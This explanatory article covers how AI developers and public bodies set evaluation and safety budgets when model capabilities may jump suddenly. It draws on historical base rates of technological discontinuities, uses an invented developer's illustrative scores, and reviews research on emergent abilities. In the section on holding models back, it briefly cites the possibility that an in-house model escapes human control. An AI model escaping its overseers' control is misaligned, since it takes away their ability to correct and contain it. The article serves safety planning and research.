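# How to set evaluation and safety budgets when AI capabilities may jump suddenly

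## What is being budgeted, and what counts as a sudden jump

A safety budget is the money, staff and computing power that an organisation sets aside to find out what AI models can do and to prevent the harm they could cause. The companies that build the models set these budgets, as do the public bodies and charities that monitor those companies. They have to commit most of the budget months ahead, for models that do not exist yet, so every safety budget contains a forecast of how fast and how steadily AI will improve.

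The concern is mostly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. They write text and software, answer expert questions, and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision.

### How developers measure ability

The basic instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that benchmarks stay useful for one to three years, after which the best models score too close to full marks for the test to distinguish between them. Tracking a longer trend requires a capability index, a single score for general ability fitted from many benchmarks.

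The best-known capability index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks, using models that have taken more than one of them to link the scores. If the same models do well on benchmark A and badly on benchmark B, B is harder, and a good score on B counts for more. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, has an ECI of about 142 at its medium setting. It scored 78% on a mock high-school mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. An index value means little by itself, so Epoch AI also fits a curve to each benchmark that converts the value back into an expected score.

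Developers use separate tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's practice. The developer writes a set of tasks that stand in for a particular kind of misuse, tries to get the model to score highly on them, and ties some score to the level of ability at which misuse becomes possible. That level is the danger threshold, where a model could cause severe harm without stronger safeguards.

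The threshold is partly a matter of choice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company said in August 2026 it would revise, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The California and New York laws on frontier AI set lower thresholds, at more than 50 people or one billion dollars of damage. Developers also differ. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found two thresholds for cyberattack ability at OpenAI, one at Google DeepMind and none at Anthropic, and noted that a model could reach OpenAI's "High" level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold.

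Scores from these evaluations also tend to understate what a model can do. A tester with a week and a modest computing budget will get less out of a model than a determined user with a year and better tools. This difference is called the elicitation gap. OpenAI therefore treats any single evaluation as a lower bound on its models' capabilities.

### What the money buys

The cheapest item in the budget is the screening test, an automated evaluation that a developer can run on every new model. Each screening test needs an alarm level, which is a score set in advance, below the danger threshold, at which the planner must act. The safety margin is the distance between the alarm level and the danger threshold. OpenAI calls its screening tests "scalable evaluations" and sets an "indicative threshold" for each one.

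Deep evaluations are expensive expert studies that planners seldom run. Specialists may spend weeks attacking a model's defences, or run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. In biology, an uplift study can involve work in a real laboratory. One reason to pay for deep evaluations is to check whether the screening tests measured the right thing.

Safeguards are protective measures such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what it does, vetting its users, and securing its files against theft. They take resources both to build and to keep running. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computation used to run models) that it monitors. Safeguards also have a lead time, the interval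 between deciding on one and having it working.

Safety research produces knowledge about how to make models behave as intended, inspect their workings, and test them. A safeguard may protect only one model, but a research result can also protect later, stronger ones. For this reason, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats each month of research as lowering the danger of everything that follows, though it acknowledges that nobody has measured by how much. A planner can therefore estimate what a month of research will cost, but not how much it will reduce the danger.

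The last budget item is the reserve, which is money, staff or computing power that the planner leaves unassigned for use after an alarm. Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 illustrate how a reserve might be used. In July there was a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence then suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" cyber threshold. In response, OpenAI had staff review its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It moved safety work to the new, more secure systems first. In mid-August a significant number of workloads were still waiting.

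### Who the planners are

AI developers have the most control. They decide how large a training run to start, whether to stop one, who may use the finished model and what to test along the way. Some developers have made if-then commitments, which are promises to take a particular step if a model reaches a particular ability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares twelve developers' policies. Nine of them cover how often to test, and eight cover the conditions for halting development.

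A public evaluation institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), chooses its own tests and how much to spend on each, but it usually cannot stop a release, and its funding is set by others. In the United States, Congress sets the funding. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year as part of a plan for AI that automates AI research.

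Regulators mostly impose duties that developers must pay to meet. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices line up with California's law and the European Union's code of practice. Funders have the fewest powers but the most freedom over what to fund, since they can pay for work that no developer needs for its next release. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has argued that capability evaluations are not on track for the role people expect them to play, which is the sort of gap a funder can fill.

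### Four things that people call a jump

An invented developer, Calder, can help distinguish the meanings. All its figures are illustrative. Calder finishes a new frontier model every three months and tests each one with the same dangerous-capability evaluation, which is scored from 0 to 100. Its latest model scores 60, and each recent model has scored 2 points higher than the one before. Calder sets the danger threshold at 70. The safeguards for a model at that threshold take nine months to put in place.

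Here are four ways the next fifteen months could go. The artefact takes two rows, because Calder tests some of those models twice.

| Calder's scores (invented) | Now | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step in level | 60 | 62 | 64 | 76 | 78 | 80 |
| Change of slope | 60 | 62 | 64 | 69 | 74 | 79 |
| Smooth trend crossing the danger threshold | 60 | 62 | 64 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
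| Artefact of the test: scores as first reported | 60 | 62 | 64 | 76 | 78 | 80 |
| Artefact of the test: every model under the later conditions | 70 | 72 | 74 | 76 | 78 | 80 |

In the step, the nine-month model gains 12 points instead of the 2 Calder expected, and then the old pace resumes. At that pace, a score of 76 was due in two years, so it has come fifteen months early. (AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) also measures historical jumps by how many years early the progress arrived.) This is a sudden jump, or discontinuity, in the strict sense of a gain that arrives at once but would have taken many months or years at the earlier rate. It calls for spending before the jump, on safeguards that already work and on a reserve, because with a nine-month lead time, protection bought afterwards would come too late.

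A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of progress. From the ninth month, each of Calder's models gains 5 points instead of 2. The first reading after the change, 69, is only 3 points above the old trend, which Calder could easily attribute to luck. By the fifteenth month the difference is 9 points and still growing. Calder should respond by spending at a permanently higher rate, because every future deadline has moved closer. For AI self-improvement, the threshold for danger is itself a rate of progress. OpenAI defines "Critical" self-improvement partly as producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping that up for several months. Anterola and colleagues also propose a threshold for automated AI research that depends on the observed rate of progress.

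With the smooth trend, Calder's models keep gaining 2 points each, and one of them reaches 70 in the fifteenth month. What people can do with the model then changes abruptly, which may surprise a government or a newspaper that never saw the scores. Calder can forecast the date, so it needs safeguards that are ready by then and hardly any reserve.

The artefact is hard to tell from the step because Calder first reports the same scores in both cases. Suppose that in the ninth month its testers began to allow each model much more computation per task. When they retest the older models on the same terms, those models score 70, 72 and 74, and the jump disappears. In a similar real case, AISI reported in March 2026 that modest compute limits understate what models can do on cyber tasks, and it has since run models with large budgets in software engineering, mathematics and healthcare as well. The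 money should go first to retesting old models under the new conditions, before anyone pays for safeguards against a jump that may not have happened.

Even when a jump is false, the capability level can still be a concern. On the corrected scores, Calder's current model is already at the danger threshold. Data contamination has the opposite effect. If a model's training data included the test questions, its score is inflated, and both the jump and the level may be false.

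### The planning problem

If Calder trusts its trend, the sensible plan is to wait six months before starting on the safeguards. This wastes nothing, because they will be ready in the fifteenth month, just as the trend reaches 70. But if the step comes in the ninth month, Calder will have a model that scores 76 and safeguards that won't be ready for another six months. In the change-of-slope case, the safeguards will be three months late.

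Calder can then hold the model back, but doing so is costly and delays research. In the summer of 2026, among other measures, OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold with no set end date. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described pauses and withheld models as part of how it now paces its work. Holding a model back also doesn't remove the danger. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) lists what can go wrong with a model kept in-house: outsiders may steal it, its own developers may misuse it, or it may escape human control before its training has finished.

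If Calder instead starts today, the safeguards will be ready in the ninth month, in time for both the step and the change of slope. If progress stays smooth, Calder will spend six months running them on models that do not need them. The safeguards may also fit badly because, as Shah and colleagues observe, protective measures are much easier to design once developers know how an ability will arise. Starting today also won't protect against a step in the third month. To be safe against a jump at any date, Calder would always have to run safeguards meant for models far stronger than any it has. Unpredictable progress requires wider safety margins, and Shah and colleagues accept that in the extreme case adequate protection becomes unaffordable.

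Governments face a version of this, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof can leave society exposed.

To choose between the plans, a planner has to assume something about the future. One option is approximate continuity, which Shah and colleagues adopt for Google DeepMind. This is the assumption that general ability will grow fairly smoothly with the inputs to AI development (computation, data and research effort), with no large jumps relative to those inputs. A planner who accepts it can extrapolate, prepare for the next few generations of models and leave more distant dangers for later. The assumption allows for surprises that are not too large (no leap from complete failure at a task to reliable success), not too frequent, and confined to a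 narrow ability.

The other candidate is to assume that capabilities may jump suddenly. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* argues that dangers could emerge with little warning, because new abilities have surprised even the models' developers and future gains may be discontinuous. It concludes that testing and reporting should start much earlier in development than they would for other technologies. The assumption also affects when to test. One developer promised to test when a model showed meaningful new capabilities, and perhaps more often if progress outran its "safety buffer". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) prefers a frequent, regular schedule, because a jump may already be too large for the safeguards by the time anyone notices it.

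The two assumptions are closer than they look, because approximate continuity means that ability grows smoothly with inputs, not necessarily with time. If AI systems take over much of the work of AI research, those inputs will surge. Ability could then leap within a single quarter and still match what the inputs predict. Shah and colleagues think there is a significant chance of this once AI reaches expert level in machine-learning research. Calder's budget is based on calendar time, so even if Calder accepts approximate continuity, it has to track research effort and effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms). The forecast of 2 points a quarter holds only while those inputs grow at their usual pace.

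## Estimating how often jumps happen from the history of technology

To choose between waiting and starting today, Calder needs some idea of how likely a jump is. Its own record doesn't help much, because a few models that each gained 2 points provide little evidence about rare events. A planner can instead collect measurements of older technologies with longer records, such as ships, bridges and explosives, count the jumps, and divide by the number of years. This gives a base rate, which is the frequency to assume before considering anything special about AI.

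### The AI Impacts count

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, made such a count between 2015 and 2020. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. Where it could find data, it chose something to measure, such as the length of the longest bridge span, and ended up with 38 trends.

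It measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention has now raised it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but it took five years, so the jump is 95 years. For exponential trends, the same calculation works on logarithms. Calder's step from 64 to 76 is 12 points on a trend of 8 points a year, or eighteen months of progress in three months, so it came fifteen months early. Because the formula subtracts the waiting time, a technology that stagnates for a century and then catches up with its old trend does not count as a jump.

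AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years, classed those of 10 to 100 years as moderate, and classed longer ones as large. A researcher then judged whether each jump was a clear departure from the earlier trend, which AI Impacts called "robust", or could be noise in a patchy record.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that caused large, robust jumps, five that caused moderate, robust ones, and 48 that caused less clear ones. The ten large cases are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile, nuclear weapons and a high-temperature superconductor. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. (The paper's opening mentions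 37 trends, but its percentages use 38.)

### Nuclear weapons and superconductors

An explosive can be rated by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of it. This number rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500 in 1945. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, or more than 3,000 years on other reasonable readings of the trend.

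The jump from conventional explosives to atomic bombs does not clearly show up in cost. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, in 2014 dollars. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including its share of the development costs. The cost data are poor, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but they show no clear gain, so anyone tracking only the price of explosives would have missed the jump.

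Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. From 1911 the record temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin (K) a year, and physicists thought the theory of the time ruled out anything above about 30 K. In 1986 a new kind of ceramic reached 35 K, 26 years ahead of the trend. A related material reached 93 K the next year. That 58 K gain would have taken about 141 years at the old rate but took one, so the jump was 140 years. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the pace then rose to 5.7 K a year.

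Progress in superconductors jumped and changed pace at the same time, which seems to be common. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, Calder should treat a jump as a sign that more fast progress is coming, rather than expect the old pace to resume.

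### Why the count is an upper bound

Large robust jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.001 a year per trend, or once in a thousand years. But AI Impacts looked for technologies that had jumped, so its sample will contain more jumps than a random one would. The group therefore describes its frequencies as, at best, an upper bound for technological trends in general.

The rate may also be higher than these estimates suggest. AI Impacts studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest. Most of the jumps it found came after 1800, but some of the records go back thousands of years, and those early centuries lower the average even though they have little relevance to planning today. When AI Impacts pooled all the years of all the trends, the rate fell to about 0.02% a year.

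Studies that did not set out to find jumps describe steadier progress. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) draw on measurements of more than 30 technological domains, which improved at very different but roughly constant yearly rates. They cite earlier work that found long-run trends to be random walks around an exponential. In this model, each year brings the usual percentage gain plus or minus a random deviation, which carries forward into later years. This evidence also has a selection problem, because long-run rates can be estimated only for technologies with long records. The domains cover less than 15% of US patents.

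Even steady progress looks uneven up close. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) modelled 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries, as series of steps with flat periods in between. The average wait between steps was 1.25 years for magnetic storage and 3.63 years for LED lighting. When they predicted the last five years of each record from the earlier data, their model had a median error of 0.13 on a logarithmic scale, against 0.30 for a smooth exponential, though the two tied on percentage error. The steps are partly a result of measurement, because the study recorded only products on sale. AI developers also release models at intervals, so some unevenness is normal and only a gain well beyond the usual step should count as a jump.

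### Sudden spending

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost the equivalent of roughly 1% of America's 1943 GDP, spread over a few years. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) speculates that physics set the size of the jump in explosive power and that the money mainly made it happen sooner. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so a weak first bomb was barely possible.

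Money may also have mattered because a large enough project can skip the clumsy early versions that would otherwise give a warning. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, notes that the first version of a new technology is nearly always poor. The first transatlantic telegraph, for example, took most of a day to send a short message and failed within weeks. The atomic bomb was the clearest exception Korzekwa knew of, because its builders had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from scarce materials. Korzekwa offers the paper's patterns tentatively and estimates about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

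Other jumps happened because someone decided to pay for something that was already possible. The *Great Eastern*, which lost money for years, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that large was a good idea.

A surge of spending produces a smaller jump, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, when a field is already growing fast. In an online debate about AI, one participant imagined a secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, costing about $1 trillion when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. At the rate AI computation was then growing, that ten-thousandfold increase would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead. AI Impacts would not have recorded this jump because it falls short of the ten-year threshold. It would still be a disaster for Calder,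 because building safeguards would take nine months.

### Sempere's survey

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. After reading briefly about each, Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps seemed big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

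To compare this with AI Impacts, Sempere guessed that a closer look would confirm about a third of the twelve as large and robust. That leaves 4 in 50, which Sempere rounded to a 10% chance that a technology ever makes such a jump. The yearly rate depends on the starting date. The average wait for a big jump was 1,055 years when counted from the first mention of each technology. It was 88 years, or about 1% a year, when printing was left out and the count began in 1750 or at the technology's beginning, whichever came later. Multiplying this 1% by the 10% chance that a technology ever jumps gives 0.1% a year.

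That matches AI Impacts' figure, which is surprising because an unselected list should give a lower one. Sempere estimated a higher rate for AI, citing forecasting experience and the possibility that the language model GPT-3 had been a jump. The estimate combines a 30% chance that AI would make a large, robust jump with a rate of perhaps 2% a year if so, which gives 0.6% a year, six times the general rate. Sempere said that this adjustment followed no principled method and might change a lot with more thought.

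A member of the AI Impacts team replied that AI Impacts' 32% was the share of promising cases that survived a close look, while Sempere had estimated how many technologies look promising in the first place. Eight technologies appeared in both surveys. Sempere had marked seven as big jumps and one as a possible medium jump, and AI Impacts had confirmed three of them. That roughly matches Sempere's guess of a third, though eight cases are very few.

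They also disagreed about what counts as one technology. Sempere's list included both robotics and condoms. A field as broad as robotics contains many separate technologies, so it is more likely to have a jump somewhere in it, and the AI Impacts researcher thought this inflated the rate. Sempere split the list into broad and narrow entries and found big jumps in 24% of each, although medium jumps were more common among the broad entries. The objection matters for AI because AI is also a broad field. A jump in its ability to diagnose cancer would count towards the total but wouldn't concern a safety planner. Sempere thought AI Impacts excluded some real jumps, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press, because the data were poor.

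### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

Shah and colleagues defend their assumption of approximate continuity by pointing to history, the record of AI so far, and the weakness of the theories that predict a jump.

The historical argument relies on AI Impacts' work and adds a reason jumps should be rare in AI. When thousands of researchers try to improve one thing, the work divides into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the problems are alternative routes to the same end, total progress is the sum of many contributions, so good and bad luck partly cancel out. Researchers also tend to take the easy gains first.

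Shah and colleagues cite evidence from AI itself that broad measures of ability follow computation fairly closely. One study predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's computation. Another extrapolated broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computation, with errors of up to 20 points. Single tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct. In their two examples, the jump came with about ten times the training computation.

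For the theoretical part, Shah and colleagues draw on earlier reviews, including AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work as well as people). One theory is that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, so whoever finds it will leap ahead. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things and jumps are still rare. Shah and colleagues take threshold effects more seriously, such as a level of coherent reasoning that unlocks many abilities at once. But they note that other technologies have thresholds too, and they expect the impact to be small. AI Impacts was more cautious and called the whole matter an open question.

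Google DeepMind concludes that it can test its safety methods on today's models and correct them as abilities grow. It plans to build defences before the abilities it foresees arrive, for example by improving misuse detection before models become better at cyberattacks. It also relies on releasing models in stages, because users may find abilities that the company missed. Emergency efforts can deal with an occasional surprise, but Shah and colleagues think such efforts are too expensive to be the normal plan.

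The argument is more convincing for general ability than for the particular abilities Calder worries about. It applies to whatever researchers are working hardest to improve, and few of them are trying to make a model better at helping to build weapons. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most. This fits AI Impacts' wider data, in which trends in features that were not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for all other trends. A dangerous ability that appears as a by-product of general training may likewise be more prone to jumps. Cyberattack skill is a partial exception, since developers work hard on programming.

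The historical evidence is also little guide to jumps smaller than ten years of progress. An error of 20 points on a benchmark would matter for Calder, which is only 10 points from its danger threshold. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a new paradigm (a fundamentally different way of building AI) could invalidate both the assumption and much of their plan.

Even if capabilities advance smoothly relative to research inputs, a surge in research could also leave Calder unprepared, because its safeguards take nine calendar months. Shah and colleagues answer that AI could speed up safety work too, so a jump in calendar time would look closer to the trend when measured against the amount of thought spent preparing for it. That helps Calder only if its safeguards speed up. AI may write monitoring software faster, but vetting users and securing buildings could still take months. Calder should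 therefore convert any forecast based on inputs into dates and compare them with the actual lead times for its safeguards.

### From century-long jumps to a planning rate

The estimated frequency of jumps depends heavily on how large a jump must be to count. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, but its data contain a point around 2007 or 2008 that was four or five years ahead of the trend. A lead of that size is alarming by Calder's standard, even though a historian would consider chess progress smooth.

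On its current trend, Calder has six months before it must start on its safeguards. It is therefore concerned with jumps worth at least six months of progress, which would use up all of that time. In Calder's scores, such a jump means that a new model gains at least 6 points instead of 2.

Neither survey measured jumps as small as six months, and many of the historical records have gaps far longer than that, but a crude extrapolation is possible. Counting the unclear cases, AI Impacts found 39 jumps of at least a hundred years and 88 of at least ten, so lowering the threshold tenfold multiplied the count by about 2.3. If the same pattern continued down to six months, there would be about 250 jumps. The rate of 0.1% a year is based on 14 large, robust jumps, which were caused by ten events, some of them affecting more than one trend. Since 250 is about 18 times 14, the rate for six-month jumps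 would be nearly 2% a year. Multiplying Sempere's 0.6% for AI by 18 gives about 11%.

Calder leans towards the higher figure because its test measures a by-product of training. Calder assumes that a jump worth at least six months of progress happens once every ten years. This starting rate is illustrative, and Calder should revise it as evidence from AI accumulates.

A rate of 0.1 a year is a hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. To turn it into a yearly probability, divide the year into *n* short periods, each with a 0.1/*n* chance of a jump. The chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − 0.1/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−0.1), or 0.905, as the periods get shorter. The chance of at least one jump in a year is therefore

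1 − e^(−0.1) = 0.095, or 9.5%.

This formula treats jumps as independent. If they cluster, as Grace's observation suggests, Calder should raise the rate after the first jump. Over the nine months it takes to build the safeguards, the formula gives the chance of at least one jump as 1 − e^(−0.075), or about 7%.

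## Why an AI model's abilities can jump while overall progress looks smooth

Calder's estimate of one jump every ten years gives a frequency but not a cause. The cause matters for budgeting because some kinds of jump come with months of warning and others with almost none.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge amount of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts on average. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) notes that loss has followed predictable curves while training computation grew more than ten-million-fold. But the average can fall smoothly while the losses on individual tokens change abruptly, and a smooth improvement in a model can also have abrupt consequences.

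### Chained steps

Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps and fails if any step fails. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the attack with probability *p*⁵⁰. Raising its reliability per step from 90% to 99% therefore raises its chance of completing the attack from 0.5% to 60.5%.

A model's rise in success rate on a long task can look sudden even if the model improves steadily. Suppose a task requires 50 correct steps in a row, and each new model makes half as many mistakes per step as the last. As the error rate per step falls from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, the success rate on the whole task climbs from 0.5% to 8%, 28% and 53%.

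The formula comes from *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), who applied it to sums in which every digit of the answer has to be right. They acknowledge that mistakes are not really independent. On a 50-step task, a model that notices and repairs its mistakes will succeed more often than the formula predicts. A model that cannot do one of the steps will fail however good it is at the other 49.

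Planners can anticipate this kind of jump by scoring each step. A 50% chance of finishing all 50 steps requires 98.6% reliability per step, and planners can track progress towards that figure from the start. They may miss this progress if they score only complete attacks, because at 90% reliability per step there is a 60% chance that 100 attempts will all fail.

Some evidence suggests that models learn component skills before the tasks that combine them. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed nine small and medium-sized language models through training on 91 tasks, 38 of which chained simpler ones together, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. The chained tasks mostly emerged after their components. Different models also acquired the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean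 an identical order), but only when the researchers used a fixed pass mark rather than one relative to each model's best score. These tasks are also far simpler than a cyberattack.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2022 Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when scores rose sharply. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

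Wei and colleagues already suspected that the scoring contributed to the jumps. A test that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer can hide gradual improvement, and on six of the tasks they found that small models were getting better at predicting the right answer while their accuracy stayed near chance. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no partly correct answers.

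Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing, since a model gets the mark only if it gives the right option the highest probability. They examined the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% appeared under two scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by counting wrong digits instead, the jump became a smooth slope. With more test questions, even the smallest models did slightly better than chance. The team also made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image models by choosing a strict enough score.

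Later work has found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes research by Du and colleagues, who related abilities to the loss a model has reached and found a tipping point even when they used continuous scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that scoring explains some but not all of the reported jumps. Researchers still cannot reliably tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

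*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump is real by using a continuous score, comparing questions of equal difficulty, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and looking for internal measures that changed before the jump.

But the strict score is often the one that matters to a safety planner. A weapon design with one fatal error doesn't work, so the danger can arrive abruptly even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the underlying ability improves smoothly. Continuous scores help show that a model is improving, but they may not predict when it will pass the strict test. Wei and colleagues could see the small models' predictions improving but could not tell at what size accuracy would rise sharply.

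### Skills learned one at a time

A smooth loss curve can also be the sum of many small jumps. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that knowledge comes in units, such as a fact or a method of arithmetic, which a network either has or lacks. Training adds the most frequently useful units first. If the *k*th unit is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), where α is a positive constant, then the loss a network could still remove after learning *n* units depends on the combined frequency of the units it lacks. That sum is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α, which is the kind of smooth curve researchers observe.

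To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks, with α set to 0.4. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of ones and zeros included an odd number of ones. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly and at different times, while the average loss over all examples fell smoothly. The most common subtask makes up about a third of the examples and the hundredth most common about one in 1,800, so learning the latter barely changes the average.

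The pattern is less clear in real language. Michaud and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, and found that the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size. On most tokens, it fell at several sizes. Under the theory, this happens because several units contribute to each prediction. If so, a dangerous ability that draws on many units should arrive more gradually than one that is missing only a single unit.

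There are clear cases of hidden jumps in language models. Barez and colleagues describe the formation of induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In one set of models, these heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The models' use of earlier text improved sharply in the same period, but the overall loss showed only a small bump.

Researchers disagree about what determines the order in which a model learns skills. One explanation is how often each skill appears in the training text, in which case a rare and dangerous skill will arrive late and barely change the loss. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists alternatives, including accounts in which one skill unlocks the next or broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. If skills depend on prerequisites, a planner can test for those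 and get a warning. The order that Liu and colleagues found fits this prerequisite account, although component skills may also be more common in the training text than the tasks built from them.

In one version of the theory, a model needs a minimum number of training examples to learn each unit, which suggests that a developer could block a skill by removing its examples. Barez and colleagues report that when developers filtered material on biological hazards out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge.

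### Delayed generalisation

Grokking is a jump late in a single training run, when a network that fit its training examples long before suddenly starts to succeed on new ones. The standard demonstration uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Accuracy on unfamiliar sums stays near chance long after the network has mastered the training sums, then rises sharply.

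Researchers who examined such networks found that a general method had been forming throughout the plateau, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy jumped when the general method was complete and the memorising parts disappeared. An internal measure of the general method would have given warning of the jump, but the researchers knew what to measure only because they had already analysed a finished network.

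Large language models train under different conditions. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that they see most of their text only about once, learn from many sources, and have to generalise to a wide range of tasks. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by tracking a model's exposure to particular phrases, and found delayed generalisation in five areas of grammar. Grammar is very different from weapons-related abilities, and Barez and colleagues caution that the numerical results of grokking experiments have not been shown to carry over to large-scale training. They add that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective.

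A planner should therefore not rely too heavily on a reassuring test taken halfway through training. The finished model needs its own test.

### Chance differences between training runs

Large training runs cost so much that developers seldom repeat them. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated small runs many times, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its data. In one experiment they trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

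As the networks got larger, the share that succeeded grew gradually. But anyone who trained only one network of each size could have seen a sudden jump at the size where, by chance, their network first landed in the successful group instead of the failing one. With other random seeds, the same experiment would have shown steady improvement.

The team found a similar split in the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an existing language model. They reset its final layers and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU exam questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mix, most of the retrained models scored near zero. At 10%, some still did, while others scored at or above the level of guessing. Above 20%, all reached at least that level. Much of this change came from learning to answer in the required format. But the models still fell into two groups under a continuous score,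 so all-or-nothing marking cannot fully explain the split.

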